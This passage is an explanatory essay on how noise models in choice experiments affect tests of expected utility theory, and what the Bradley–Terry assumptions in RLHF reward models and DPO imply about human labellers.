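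Ruling out defaults helps only a little. Any rewards that put the majority's choice first in every compared pair will then fit the choices, if attention is set to the log-odds divided by the reward gap. Choices can therefore refute this version only if the majorities form a cycle, and one cannot infer the size of the reward gaps from them. If nobody compares a with b, as in the example with the technical answer, it may also be impossible to infer which is better.

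Xing proposes measuring attention and raising it. Companies that collect labels could record response times and other signs of effort, and could treat an even split on a safety-relevant question as a sign that people may not have evaluated the answers. They could also make hidden flaws easier to see. In the experiment with bars, responses took an average of 2.2 seconds when the two options were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times carried information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not.

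Response times may be less useful for hidden flaws. If people gather evidence at a rate that depends on attention times the reward gap, as in a drift-diffusion model, they take as long to judge a large gap they barely notice as a small gap they see clearly. A quick but evenly split vote would still suggest that people had only skimmed the answers. It would be more direct to plant an error of known seriousness in one of two otherwise identical answers and count how often people choose the answer without it. This would measure attention to that kind of error, but people might be better or worse at spotting other kinds.

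## Whether a failed test refutes the utility or the noise model

When choice frequencies don't match a prediction, either the utilities or the noise model must be wrong, but the mismatch alone doesn't show which. Suppose someone chooses a hundred times between £30 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of £40, and a hundred times between a 25 per cent chance of £30 and a 20 per cent chance of £40. They take the £30 option 80 times in the first pair and 59 times in the second. Every chance of winning in the second pair is a quarter of what it was in the first, so under expected utility theory the same option is better in both pairs, but its advantage is only a quarter as large in the second.

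If the person picks the worse option at a fixed rate, regardless of the gap in expected utility, they should take the £30 option equally often in both pairs. Chance would then produce a difference of 21 or more choices only slightly more than one time in a thousand, so expected utility theory combined with this noise model fails the test. Under Boltzmann rationality with a constant β, the log-odds of taking the £30 option should fall from 1.39 in the first pair to a quarter of that, 0.35, in the second, which corresponds to 59 choices in a hundred. The same choices therefore fit expected utility theory almost perfectly under this second noise model.

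The general argument runs as follows:

1. A utility claim U implies no choice frequencies without a noise model N.
2. U and N together imply that the frequencies lie within certain limits.
3. The observed frequencies fall outside those limits.
4. So U and N are not both true.
5. Some other noise model would have reproduced the frequencies with U.
6. So anyone who wants to keep U can do so by changing the noise model.

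In 1906, the physicist Pierre Duhem made the same argument as the first four steps, but about physics. An experiment tests a hypothesis only together with auxiliary assumptions, such as how the instruments work, and a failure doesn't show which of them is false. The fifth step isn't guaranteed in physics, because there may be no suitable replacement for the auxiliary assumption. For choices from a menu, Haile and colleagues' theorem guarantees it, but only if the noise can take any form.

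With restricted noise, the fifth step can fail. Suppose the person had taken the £30 option only 35 times in the second pair. If that option is better, so few choices of it would occur less than 0.2 per cent of the time under any noise model in which the better option wins at least half the time. Nor, under such a noise model, could the other option plausibly be better, given the 80 choices of £30 in the first pair. To keep expected utility theory, one would have to accept that this person usually picks the option they like less. (This reasoning requires one person's choices. In a group, a minority with strong preferences can turn a 51 per cent share for the £30 option into 43 per cent, even if everyone follows expected utility theory with constant β.)

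### Two noise models for the same dispute

Economists ran into this problem when they tried to replace expected utility theory. Experiments had found many apparent violations, and theorists had proposed many alternatives. In November 1994, *Econometrica* published two papers that compared the theories using different noise models.

Camerer and Harless (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, assumed a fixed error rate. They objected that earlier tests usually counted the answers consistent with a theory and ignored any pattern in the rest. Hey (1999), in *Comparing Theories*, gives an example with ten questions, where expected utility theory allows only all "left" or all "right" answers. Someone who answers "left" once and "right" nine times seems closer to the theory than someone who alternates, but neither matches it. Under the theory, the first person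 made at least one error and the second made five, so with an error rate of 10 per cent the first person's answers are about 6,600 times as likely as the second's.

Camerer and Harless applied their method to 23 data sets containing several thousand choices. The four theories with the best trade-offs between fit and simplicity were expected value, expected utility, prospect theory and "mixed fanning", in which aversion to risk first rises and then falls as the gambles improve. Expected utility fitted poorly when the two gambles in a pair had different possible prizes, and better when the prizes were the same. Expected utility may be false when the prizes differ, or people may find those questions harder. A model with a single error rate for all questions can't represent the second possibility.

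Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, instead added a normally distributed error with constant spread to the difference in value between two gambles, so mistakes become rarer as that difference grows. Eighty people answered 100 questions about pairs of gambles, then did so again several days later in a different order. After each session, the experimenters picked one question at random and played out the person's preferred gamble for money. According to Harrison and Rutström (2009), in *Expected Utility Theory and Prospect Theory*, Orme and Hey assumed that everyone was different, so they fitted 11 theories to each person separately. They concluded that, for many people, the data did not show several of the rival theories to be better than expected utility theory.

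### Which noise model fits better

These two papers don't allow a direct comparison of the noise models, because Camerer and Harless fitted the theories to everyone at once. Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, therefore fitted both noise models to each of Orme and Hey's 80 participants, with each of nine theories. With a fixed error rate, the best-fitting utilities are those that contradict the fewest answers. With constant-size noise, a contradicting answer counts more heavily against the utilities when they favor the rejected option by a larger gap.

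Which noise model fitted better depended on the theory. Under expected utility theory, constant-size noise fitted the answers from both sessions better than a fixed error rate for 46 of the 80 people. The fixed error rate fitted better for 48 people under one version of rank-dependent utility, in which people distort the chances of winning at least a given amount. After a penalty for extra parameters, that version with a fixed error rate was the best of the 18 combinations of theory and noise model for 25 people. Expected utility theory with either noise model was best for six people in total. These rankings count against expected utility theory as a description of everyone, but they don't show how much better the winning theories fitted.

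The better noise model also seemed to depend on the person. Carbone and Hey ranked combinations of theory and noise model by how well they fit each person, and tested whether the combinations using each noise model were scattered randomly through the ranking. At the 5 per cent level, constant-size noise did significantly better for 32 people and the fixed error rate for 21. Chance alone should have produced about four significant results in total. This test probably overstates the differences between people. Many of the theories include expected utility as a special case, so they tend to fit the same person about equally well, and even a slight advantage for one noise model could put most of its combinations at the top of the ranking.

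Carbone and Hey suggest that how people make mistakes depends on how they reach a decision. Someone who follows rank-dependent utility might rank the prizes, assign utilities, distort the probabilities and then combine them, with a chance of error at each step. Someone who follows expected utility theory might have only one step where an error could occur. If so, researchers can't assume that the same noise model fits every theory, and when they replace the theory they may have to replace the noise model too.

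### Noise that depends on the question

Both 1994 papers assumed that noise was the same for every question. Buschena and Zilberman (1992), in *Similarity of Choices and the Performance of the Expected Utility Approach*, had already found that features of the questions strongly affected people's choices. In 2000, they let the amount of noise vary with features of the gambles and reported that rival theories outperformed expected utility theory on their data if the noise was constant, but not if it varied. If so, the conclusion about expected utility theory depended on the noise model.

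However, Buschena and Zilberman (2008), in an erratum to *Generalized expected utility, heteroscedastic error, and path dependence in risky choice*, reported that a programming error had produced wrong numbers, some of which affected the interpretation of the results. The original figures are therefore poor evidence that expected utility theory does as well as its rivals once noise is allowed to vary. Hakim (2022), in *Structural Analyses of Behavioral Errors*, provides other evidence that noise varies between questions. He tested three models in which noise depends on the complexity of the task, and rejected constant noise in favour of at least two of them. But this doesn't imply that expected utility theory would do as well as its rivals if noise varied in this way.

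The conclusions can depend on the choice of noise model. In *Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making*, Drichoutis and Lusk (2014) combined three noise models with expected utility, rank-dependent utility and a mixture of the two, and obtained very different estimates of people's risk attitudes. The estimates under expected utility changed least.

Hey (2005), in *Why We Should Not Be Silent About Noise*, therefore argues that experimenters should state and discuss their assumptions about noise. Experimenters already assume some randomness when they use statistical tests, but they rarely say where it comes from, and different assumptions justify different tests. Loomes (2005), in *Modelling the Stochastic Component of Behaviour in Experiments*, likewise argues that the nature of the noise may be crucial to interpreting the data and to choosing the statistical criteria that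 favour one hypothesis over another. In the opening example, someone who used a standard test for equal proportions to compare 80 with 59 would assume that expected utility theory requires equal proportions. This is true with a fixed error rate but false with constant β.

### Testing the noise without settling the utilities

Researchers can sometimes test a noise model without first deciding which theory of utility is right. In *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk*, Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012) did this for the common assumption that each gamble has its own independent noise, whatever the alternative. They compared a long shot, a 25 per cent chance of £40, with a safer bet, a 90 per cent chance of £10 for some students and a 65 per cent chance for others. The 138 students chose between each bet and sure amounts from £4 to £10, and between each bet and 10 to 25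 per cent chances of £60. They made every choice at least three times.

People should choose a bet less often as the alternative improves, and their choices should change more gradually if the bet has more noise. Under the assumption, if the long shot is noisier than the safer bet when the alternatives are sure amounts, it must also be noisier when the alternatives are chances of £60. Butler and colleagues found that the long shot seemed noisier against the sure amounts, but the safer bet seemed noisier against the chances of £60.

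This result counts against the noise model under expected utility theory and any other theory in which a gamble's value doesn't depend on the alternative. That inference still relies on auxiliary assumptions. Under a theory based on regret, for example, the appeal of a gamble depends on what the alternative would have paid. The analysis also pooled the students' choices, and differences between their tastes could affect how quickly the shares changed. Butler and colleagues found the results compatible with random preferences, in which a person's whole utility function varies from one occasion to the next, but not with contextual utility, Wilcox's model of varying noise.

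Choices with an obviously better option provide another test. *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions* (Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues, 2010) describes a 1998 experiment in which 92 people answered 45 questions twice. In 40 of the questions, neither gamble was better in every respect, and people changed their answer 18.4 per cent of the time. In the other five, one gamble dominated the other, usually because its chance of the best prize was 5 percentage points higher and its chance of the worst was 5 points lower. People chose the dominated gamble in only 13 of 920 cases, or 1.4 per cent.

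The reversal rate can't be compared directly with the rate of dominated choices, because a slip in either session is enough to reverse an answer. If people have fixed preferences and usually follow them, a reversal rate of 18.4 per cent implies an average error rate of at least 10 per cent in each session. That is about seven times the rate at which they chose dominated gambles. Constant-size noise can't easily explain this difference, because the gaps in expected value were mostly smaller in the questions with a dominated gamble, so mistakes should have been at least as common there. Random preferences explain it well because, like the random-parameter model, they allow people to choose a dominated gamble only through an occasional lapse of attention.

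But expected utility theory with random preferences can't explain the opening example. Any utility function that favours the £30 option in the first pair also favours it in the second, so the person should choose it equally often in both. Constant-size noise can explain the fall from 80 to 59, but it explains choices involving dominated gambles less well. Someone who defended expected utility theory with constant-size noise in one experiment and random preferences in the other would be giving two incompatible explanations of why the same people's choices vary.

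### Telling a repair from an evasion

Changing a noise model after a failed test is sometimes justified. The fixed error rate was always a crude assumption, and preserving it is not a good reason to give up a theory of utility. A change is more credible if the new noise model predicts something that its designer did not use in building it. Constant-size noise does this to some extent in the opening example, because the frequency in the first pair determines the frequency in the second. It also makes a prediction about dominated gambles, but that prediction failed.

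One possible response is that people first remove dominated gambles and then choose noisily among the rest. If someone adds this step only to avoid the unwanted prediction, avoiding it is no evidence for the step. The step could gain some support by predicting, for example, that people will choose dominated gambles more often when the layout makes the dominance hard to see.

Random preferences are a less convincing way to reconcile expected utility theory with preference reversals. Many people choose a likely modest prize over an unlikely large one but put a higher price on the unlikely one, whereas the opposite inconsistency is much rarer. The economist Jacinto Braga found that some distributions of utility functions produce this asymmetry under expected utility theory, but considered those distributions hard to justify. They also can't explain why the two kinds of reversal became equally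 common in some experiments after people repeated the task and received feedback.

Predicting new choices is a stricter test than fitting, because a model with more parameters can always look better on the choices used to estimate them. Wilcox (2015) compared constant noise with three models in which noise varies between questions, and all three were better at predicting choices outside the fitted sample. This supports varying noise as a repair. The evidence for expected utility theory is more mixed. In Drichoutis and Lusk's comparison, the best predictions came from combining the contextual utility noise model with a mixture of expected and rank-dependent utility, so a better noise model did not make expected utility theory sufficient. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk*, suggests that the choice of noise model may matter far more for prediction than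 the choice between expected and rank-dependent utility. If so, good predictions may reveal little about which theory is right.

A repair is also more credible if there is evidence for it besides the choices it has to explain. A researcher who blames the difficulty of a question could measure its complexity in advance or check whether people take longer to answer it. Carbone and Hey criticise economists who say that people make fewer mistakes when more money is at stake but leave the costs and benefits of avoiding mistakes out of the theory, which they call an ad hoc modification. The modification would no longer be ad hoc if economists specified in advance how much the error rate should fall as the stakes rise.

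Independent evidence about which choices are mistakes may conflict, however. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of identifying mistaken choices between gambles. One looks for specific misconceptions, another measures people's confidence, and the third checks whether the same pattern appears in a related task where it is objectively a mistake. The three methods classified different choices as mistakes and had conflicting implications for people's genuine attitudes to risk. So a defender of expected utility theory can't dismiss a violation as a mistake just by citing whichever of these methods classifies it as one.

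### Whether "falsifiable" is too strong a word

If a utility claim can only be tested together with a noise model, one could object that the utility claim is not falsifiable. Even the combination cannot be strictly ruled out if the model gives every option a positive probability, because any finite record of choices could then occur. A researcher can therefore reject the combination only by deciding in advance how improbable a result must be to count against it.

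The objection is correct about a utility claim with no assumptions about noise. But the combination of a utility claim and a noise model can be false even if neither is testable alone, and rejecting the combination limits what one can still believe. Someone who keeps expected utility theory after the opening example has to give up the fixed error rate. If they adopt constant-size noise instead, they have to explain why people so rarely choose dominated gambles. If the person had taken the £30 option only 35 times in the second pair, keeping the theory would have required rejecting every noise model in which the better option is chosen at least half the time. Loomes and colleagues claim a result of this kind against transitivity, reporting violations that they say no "error" story can explain. Unrestricted noise can explain anything, so their claim is defensible only for noise models with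 a restriction of this kind.

A failed test is stronger evidence against the utility claim when the noise model was better supported beforehand. Suppose someone is 50 per cent confident in a utility claim and, independently, 95 per cent confident in a noise model. They then observe a result that is impossible if both are true, but equally likely whether one or both are false. Their confidence in the utility claim should fall to about 5 per cent, and their confidence in the noise model only to about 90 per cent. If they had started with 50 per cent confidence in each, both would fall to about 33 per cent. Support for the noise model from separate tests, such as those with dominated gambles, can therefore make a later failure much stronger evidence against the utility claim.

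## What reward models in RLHF assume about human choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's comparisons of its responses. Inferring a score for each response from those comparisons requires a noise model, usually Bradley–Terry.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and one response and gives the response a score. Finally, they trained the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the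 model from the first stage.

### The loss as the likelihood of a choice

Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller picks y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic curve. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices, and training looks for the scores that make this product as large as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the task into minimising a loss. If y_w is the response the labeller picked and y_l the other one, the loss for that comparison is

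−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression on differences in reward.

Suppose two responses have scores of 2 and 1. The model then gives the first a 73.1 per cent chance of winning. The loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313 if the labeller picks the first response and −log 0.269 = 1.313 if the labeller picks the second. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the scores is equal in size to the probability the model gave to the rejected response. Picking the first response widens the gap with a gradient of size 0.269, and picking the second narrows it with a gradient of size 0.731. Over many labels, these effects balance when labellers pick the first response 73.1 per cent of the time, so the fitted gap equals the log-odds of their choices.

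### From video clips to chatbots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this loss in training agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip that showed better behaviour. A clip's score was the sum of the predicted rewards at each moment. If a contractor judged the clips equally good, the label was split equally between them. If the contractor couldn't compare them, the researchers left the pair out.

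Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance that the contractor answered at random, reasoning that people make some errors at a constant rate, however obvious the better clip is. The probability of picking the first clip then becomes 0.9 × σ(gap) + 0.05. For a gap of 1, this lowers the probability only from 73.1 to 70.8 per cent, but the assumption matters more when the gap is large. With a gap of 10, under the plain model, someone would pick the worse clip once in 22,000 choices, and a single such choice produces a loss of 10. With the allowance for random answers, the worse clip always has at least a 5 per cent chance of being picked, so the loss from one choice can't exceed 3.0 and a careless click distorts the scores less. The loss that Ouyang and colleagues published has no such allowance.

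The plain loss remains common. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which scores text, images, video and audio, describes it as standard practice. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used it to train a reward model on human comparisons, starting from a 72-billion-parameter language model. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) also uses it, and notes that language models acting as judges often produce the labels in preference data.

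Some open projects train on preference labels that don't record anyone's choice. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on the Allen Institute for AI's open language models, describes training on pairs of responses built to differ clearly in quality. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of these pairs match a response from a model with 32 billion parameters with one from a model with 0.6 billion, and the larger model's response is labelled as preferred. A GPT model judged another 125,000. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training on the Olmo 3 pairs labelled by model size. Since no labeller chose between the responses in those pairs, the Bradley–Terry formula is only a training tool there and doesn't describe random variation in anyone's choices. *Olmo 3* accordingly presents training on preference pairs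 as a way to improve the model's capabilities, whereas earlier work had mainly presented it as a way to learn people's preferences.

### The commitments in the formula

When the labels do come from people, the loss commits the developer to five claims about how those people choose.

| Commitment | Where it appears in the loss | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Each response has one score | r depends on x and y, but not on the labeller | Half the labellers like long responses and half like short ones |
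| The score gap equals the log-odds | σ is the logistic curve | People slip at a constant rate, however large the gap |
| Precision is the same for every labeller and question | No multiplier stands in front of the gap | Some labellers are tired, or a question is hard to judge |
| Scores don't depend on what else was shown | r(x, y) leaves out the other responses | A response looks better beside a worse version of itself |
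| Labels are independent | The losses are added together | A labeller ranks several responses at once |

The first commitment applies to differences between people as well as to one person's inconsistency. If 60 per cent of labels favour a response, every labeller may be picking it 60 per cent of the time, or six labellers in ten may always pick it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the standard approach treats labellers as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth.

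*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) relies on Gumbel noise, which also produces Luce's model, for the second commitment, the logistic link. For the third, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes models that multiply the score gap by a separate β for each labeller. The standard loss sets every β to 1. When there are several labellers, this does more than fix the unit of the scores, because it assumes that all labellers have the same β.

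Rankings like those OpenAI collected break the fifth commitment. A ranking of four responses yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled these pairs together as if they were separate labels, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, but their loss still treats the pairs as independent choices. Independent pairwise choices among three equally good responses form a circle one time in four, which a ranking can never do. The Luce model has its own formula for rankings, Plackett–Luce, in which the labeller picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. It gives each ranking of three equally good responses a probability of 1/6, while multiplying the Bradley–Terry probabilities gives 1/8.

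### What preference labels can test

A direct test of the model needs choice frequencies, which preference datasets rarely contain. Halpern and colleagues describe the data as a sparse sample of comparisons by a small subset of people. They add that when a pair has several labels, many prominent systems keep only the majority's choice, so a six-to-four split is recorded the same way as a unanimous vote.

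If each response appears in only one pair, and each pair has one label, scoring every winner above its loser is always possible and fits every label. The loss keeps falling as the gaps between the scores grow. The only constraint is that a single network has to score all the responses, and this constraint can be weak. According to Liu and colleagues, LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model, represents a response internally with 4,096 features. A weighted sum of those features can reproduce any labels on 4,096 pairs, as long as no pair's feature differences are a weighted sum of the other pairs' differences. A good fit to the training labels is therefore weak evidence about how people choose.

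Labels that the network has not seen provide a better test, but they mostly test how well it ranks responses. Accuracy depends only on which response has the higher score, so it would be the same under any increasing link function. Checking calibration also tests the link function. Among pairs whose scores differ by about 1, the higher-scoring response should win about 73 per cent of the time, and with many such pairs, one label for each is enough to check this. But the average can be right when the individual probabilities are wrong. If labellers pick the higher-scoring response 96 per cent of the time in half of these pairs and 50 per cent of the time in the other half, the overall rate is still 73 per cent.

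Checking the cycle sum requires three responses to the same prompt and labels on all three pairs. The prompt must be the same because labellers never compare responses to different prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that adding the same number to the scores of all the responses to one prompt leaves every choice probability unchanged. With two responses per prompt, the model therefore implies no equations to test. With four it implies three, and with nine it implies 28. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) argues that this kind of score also makes it hard to set a threshold above which a response counts as good.

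Even then, the researcher needs many labels on each pair. Suppose labellers pick a over b, b over c and a over c, each 75 per cent of the time. The cycle sum is 1.10 instead of zero, but detecting this at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent probability would take about 104 labels per pair, or more than 300 for a single prompt.

A weaker test needs only one label per pair. If a different labeller judges each of the three pairs, the Bradley–Terry model implies that circles (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) will appear in at most a quarter of prompts on average, which is the rate when the responses are equally good. A clearly higher share would refute the model. But the test would miss most violations, and it can't be run on OpenAI's rankings because a ranking can't contain a circle.

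If labellers see only pairs of responses, their choices can't be used to test IIA across menus. OpenAI's labellers saw larger menus, but splitting their rankings into pairs discards the information about which other responses they saw. A researcher could test IIA by showing the same two responses alongside different alternatives to similar groups of labellers, then comparing each group's odds of preferring the first response to the second.

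The logistic link is also hard to distinguish from Thurstone's Case V, but the two are so similar that this rarely matters. The assumption that labellers are equally precise is easier to check, provided the dataset records who gave each label and several people judged the same pairs. Liu and colleagues recommend studying differences between users in PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on responses from several language models. It is harder to establish whether questions differ in difficulty, because of the ambiguity Xing found between attention and the reward gap.

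### What agreement rates leave open

Developers often report the rate at which two labellers agree. Ouyang and colleagues found that the labellers who supplied their training data agreed 72.6 per cent of the time, plus or minus 1.5 points. A separate group who had supplied no training data agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. For comparison, they cite 73 per cent agreement among researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' earlier project on summaries.

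Very different choice probabilities can produce the same agreement rate, because the rate is an average over pairs of responses. If each labeller picks a given response with probability p, two labellers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A rate of 72.6 per cent could mean that p is 84 per cent for the better response in every pair, or that labellers are unanimous on 45 per cent of pairs and split evenly on the rest.

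A perfect reward model would predict 84 per cent of individual labels in the first of these cases, but only 73 per cent in the second. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted 72.4 per cent of the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on, and 69.6 per cent for other labellers. The 72.4 per cent could therefore be close to the best possible or more than ten points below it. Ten labels on each of a few hundred pairs would be enough to distinguish the two cases. Most pairs would split roughly eight to two in the first case, while in the second many votes would be unanimous and many evenly split.

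Disagreement between labellers also differs from the reversals by individual students that Camerer measured. Two labellers with firm but different tastes could disagree on 27 per cent of pairs without either ever changing their mind. Asking the same labeller about the same pair again would separate inconsistency from differences in taste.

### Precision, the scale of reward and the penalty

The final stage of RLHF balances the score against the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x, and π(y|x) the corresponding probability for the model in training. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

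sum over y of π(y|x) · [ r(x, y) − λ·log( π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ) ].

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithmic term, averaged over the model's responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. To find the best π, define

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/λ ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to maximise then equals λ·log Z(x) minus λ times the KL divergence between π and π\*. Only the divergence depends on π, and it is smallest when π equals π\*. The ideal trained model is therefore itself a Luce chooser, with weights that combine the starting model's habits with the exponential of the reward, and with a precision of 1/λ.

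For any two responses, training multiplies the starting model's odds of producing one rather than the other by exp(gap/λ). Since exp(gap) is the labellers' odds, the multiplier is the labellers' odds raised to the power 1/λ. Suppose labellers pick a over b 73.1 per cent of the time, which is odds of 2.72 to 1, and the starting model produces each equally often. If λ is 1, the trained model favours a at the same odds as the labellers. If λ is 0.5, its odds are the square of the labellers' odds, so it produces a in 88 per cent of the cases where it gives one of the two. If λ is 0.1, it favours a by about 22,000 to 1.

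If a developer hires labellers with the same values but twice the precision, they will pick a 88 per cent of the time, and the reward model will learn a gap of 2 instead of 1. With λ still at 0.5, the trained model will produce a 98 per cent of the time instead of 88, even though the labellers value a no more than before. Doubling λ to 1 would cancel the change, because the reward affects the solution only through its ratio to λ.

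Adding the same amount to every response's score doesn't change the ideal model, because that amount cancels in Z(x). Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores this way so that the contractors' own written responses averaged zero. Rescaling the scores does change the ideal model. Christiano and colleagues normalised rewards to a constant standard deviation, which would remove the effect of doubling every labeller's precision, but would also give the same spread of rewards to a set of nearly equal clips and a set of very unequal ones.

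Developers can choose the penalty weight λ by trial rather than calculate it from how consistent the labellers are. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), for example, tried values of 5 and 10 and kept the model that performed best. This can compensate for the labellers' average precision without measuring it, but not for differences in precision between questions, because the same λ applies to every prompt.

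### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on the labels without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the formula for π\* and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = λ·log( π\*(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ) + λ·log Z(x).

Z(x) would be very expensive to compute, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses in a comparison, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the reward-model loss, with the model in training in place of π\*, gives

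−log σ( λ·log( π(y_w|x)/π₀(y_w|x) ) − λ·log( π(y_l|x)/π₀(y_l|x) ) ).

A response's score is now λ times the logarithm of how much more likely training has made it. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the winner and halved that of the loser, and λ is 0.5. The scores are 0.35 and −0.35, the model gives the winner a 2/3 chance of being picked, and the loss is 0.41. (Papers on DPO usually write β for λ, although it is the penalty weight and not the labellers' precision.)

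DPO makes the same assumptions about the labellers as the reward model did. Liu and colleagues note that it keeps the single score per response and the Bradley–Terry link. The loss still has no term for the labeller, the difficulty of the question or other responses on display. DPO adds no restrictions of its own. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that its scores can represent any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model, up to a constant for each prompt.

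When a pair has only one label, or several that all agree, the DPO loss keeps falling as the loser's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of λ. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains that DPO enforces the penalty only at the ideal solution, not during training, and that it tends to overfit when preferences are deterministic. Pairs that count the larger model's response as preferred are deterministic by design, so developers have to limit the drift in other ways, such as stopping training early.

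*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses an example to show which parts of the reward DPO can recover. The prompt is an engine's mileage, and the two responses are to keep the engine or replace it. At low mileage, the true rewards are 1.0 for keeping and −0.5 for replacing, and DPO's formula returns 0.24 and −1.26. At high mileage, the true rewards are 0.2 and −0.5, and the formula returns 0.30 and −0.40. The formula recovers the correct difference between keeping and replacing at each mileage, 1.5 and 0.7. But the true reward for keeping is 0.8 higher at low mileage than at high mileage, while the recovered reward is 0.06 lower. Comparisons of keeping with replacing at the same mileage cannot reveal this error, because both sets of rewards give the same choice probabilities.

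## What a reward model learns when those assumptions are false

A trained reward model assigns a score to every response even when no utility function could have produced the labels. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what the scores mean in that case, starting from the data instead of a theory of the labeller. The only information about preferences in a set of comparisons is how often each response beats each of the others it is compared with on the same prompt.

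### When Bradley–Terry fits exactly

Suppose a developer draws winning responses from one source and losing responses from another, independently of each other. Let p₊(y) be the chance that the first source produces response y, and p₋(y) the chance that the second does. A pair appears with y as the winner and z as the loser with probability p₊(y)·p₋(z), and the other way round with probability p₊(z)·p₋(y). The odds that y wins are therefore

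[ p₊(y)/p₋(y) ] / [ p₊(z)/p₋(z) ].

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)) as the score of y. Conversely, Pukdee and colleagues prove that whenever Bradley–Terry fits the win rates, some pair of independent sources would have produced the same rates.

In some Olmo 3 pairs, a large model's response counts as preferred to a small model's, which comes close to this recipe. If the large model writes a certain response 3 per cent of the time and the small one 1 per cent, the response's score is log 3, or 1.10. The score measures how much more typical the response is of the large model than of the small one. Bradley–Terry can fit such pairs perfectly even though nobody chose between the responses, so a perfect fit does not show that the labels reflect a utility. If someone instead writes each winning response by editing the losing one, the two are no longer independent, and Pukdee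 and colleagues warn that Bradley–Terry may be the wrong model.

### The closest Bradley–Terry model

When the win rates don't fit, training still has a definite target. Pukdee and colleagues split the average loss into two parts. The first depends only on the labels, and no choice of scores can reduce it. The second is an average over pairs of

ω·log(ω/q) + (1 − ω)·log( (1 − ω)/(1 − q) ),

where ω is the actual win rate and q is the win rate that the scores predict. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data. With enough labels, training therefore returns the Bradley–Terry model closest to the labellers' choices on the pairs they happened to see.

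Suppose labellers pick a over b, b over c and c over a, each two times in three. If the three pairs appear equally often, the closest Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score. Its average loss is 0.693 per comparison, whereas predicting the true win rates would lower it to 0.637. The training run looks normal because the loss settles at its minimum and every response has a score. A developer who doesn't know the 0.637 figure can't tell whether the remaining loss comes from noisy labellers or from a wrong model. Estimating that figure requires repeated labels on the same pairs.

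The share of comparisons given to each pair can decide the ranking, even if the labellers' choice probabilities stay the same. If 80 per cent of the comparisons are between a and b, and 10 per cent are on each of the other pairs, the scores become 0.28 for a, 0 for c and −0.28 for b. The model then predicts that a beats c 57 per cent of the time, although labellers pick c over a two times in three. If the developer had mostly compared b with c, b would have ranked first, and if the developer had mostly compared c with a, c would have ranked first.

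Pukdee and colleagues checked the result on simulated comparisons among 16 items. They altered a set of win rates so that no Bradley–Terry model fitted them but the closest one stayed the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the scores, measured against that closest model, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. But that model did not match the simulated labellers' win rates, so the predicted win rates were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points when the data came from the original win rates.

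The choice of pairs also matters for real datasets. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public collections and tested them all on the same general-purpose comparisons. The model trained on pairs of the same kind as the test ranked 82.2 per cent correctly. Two models, each trained on a safety-focused collection, ranked 74.0 and 74.8 per cent correctly, probably because their pairs contain little information about the differences that mattered in the test.

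### Pooling labellers with different values

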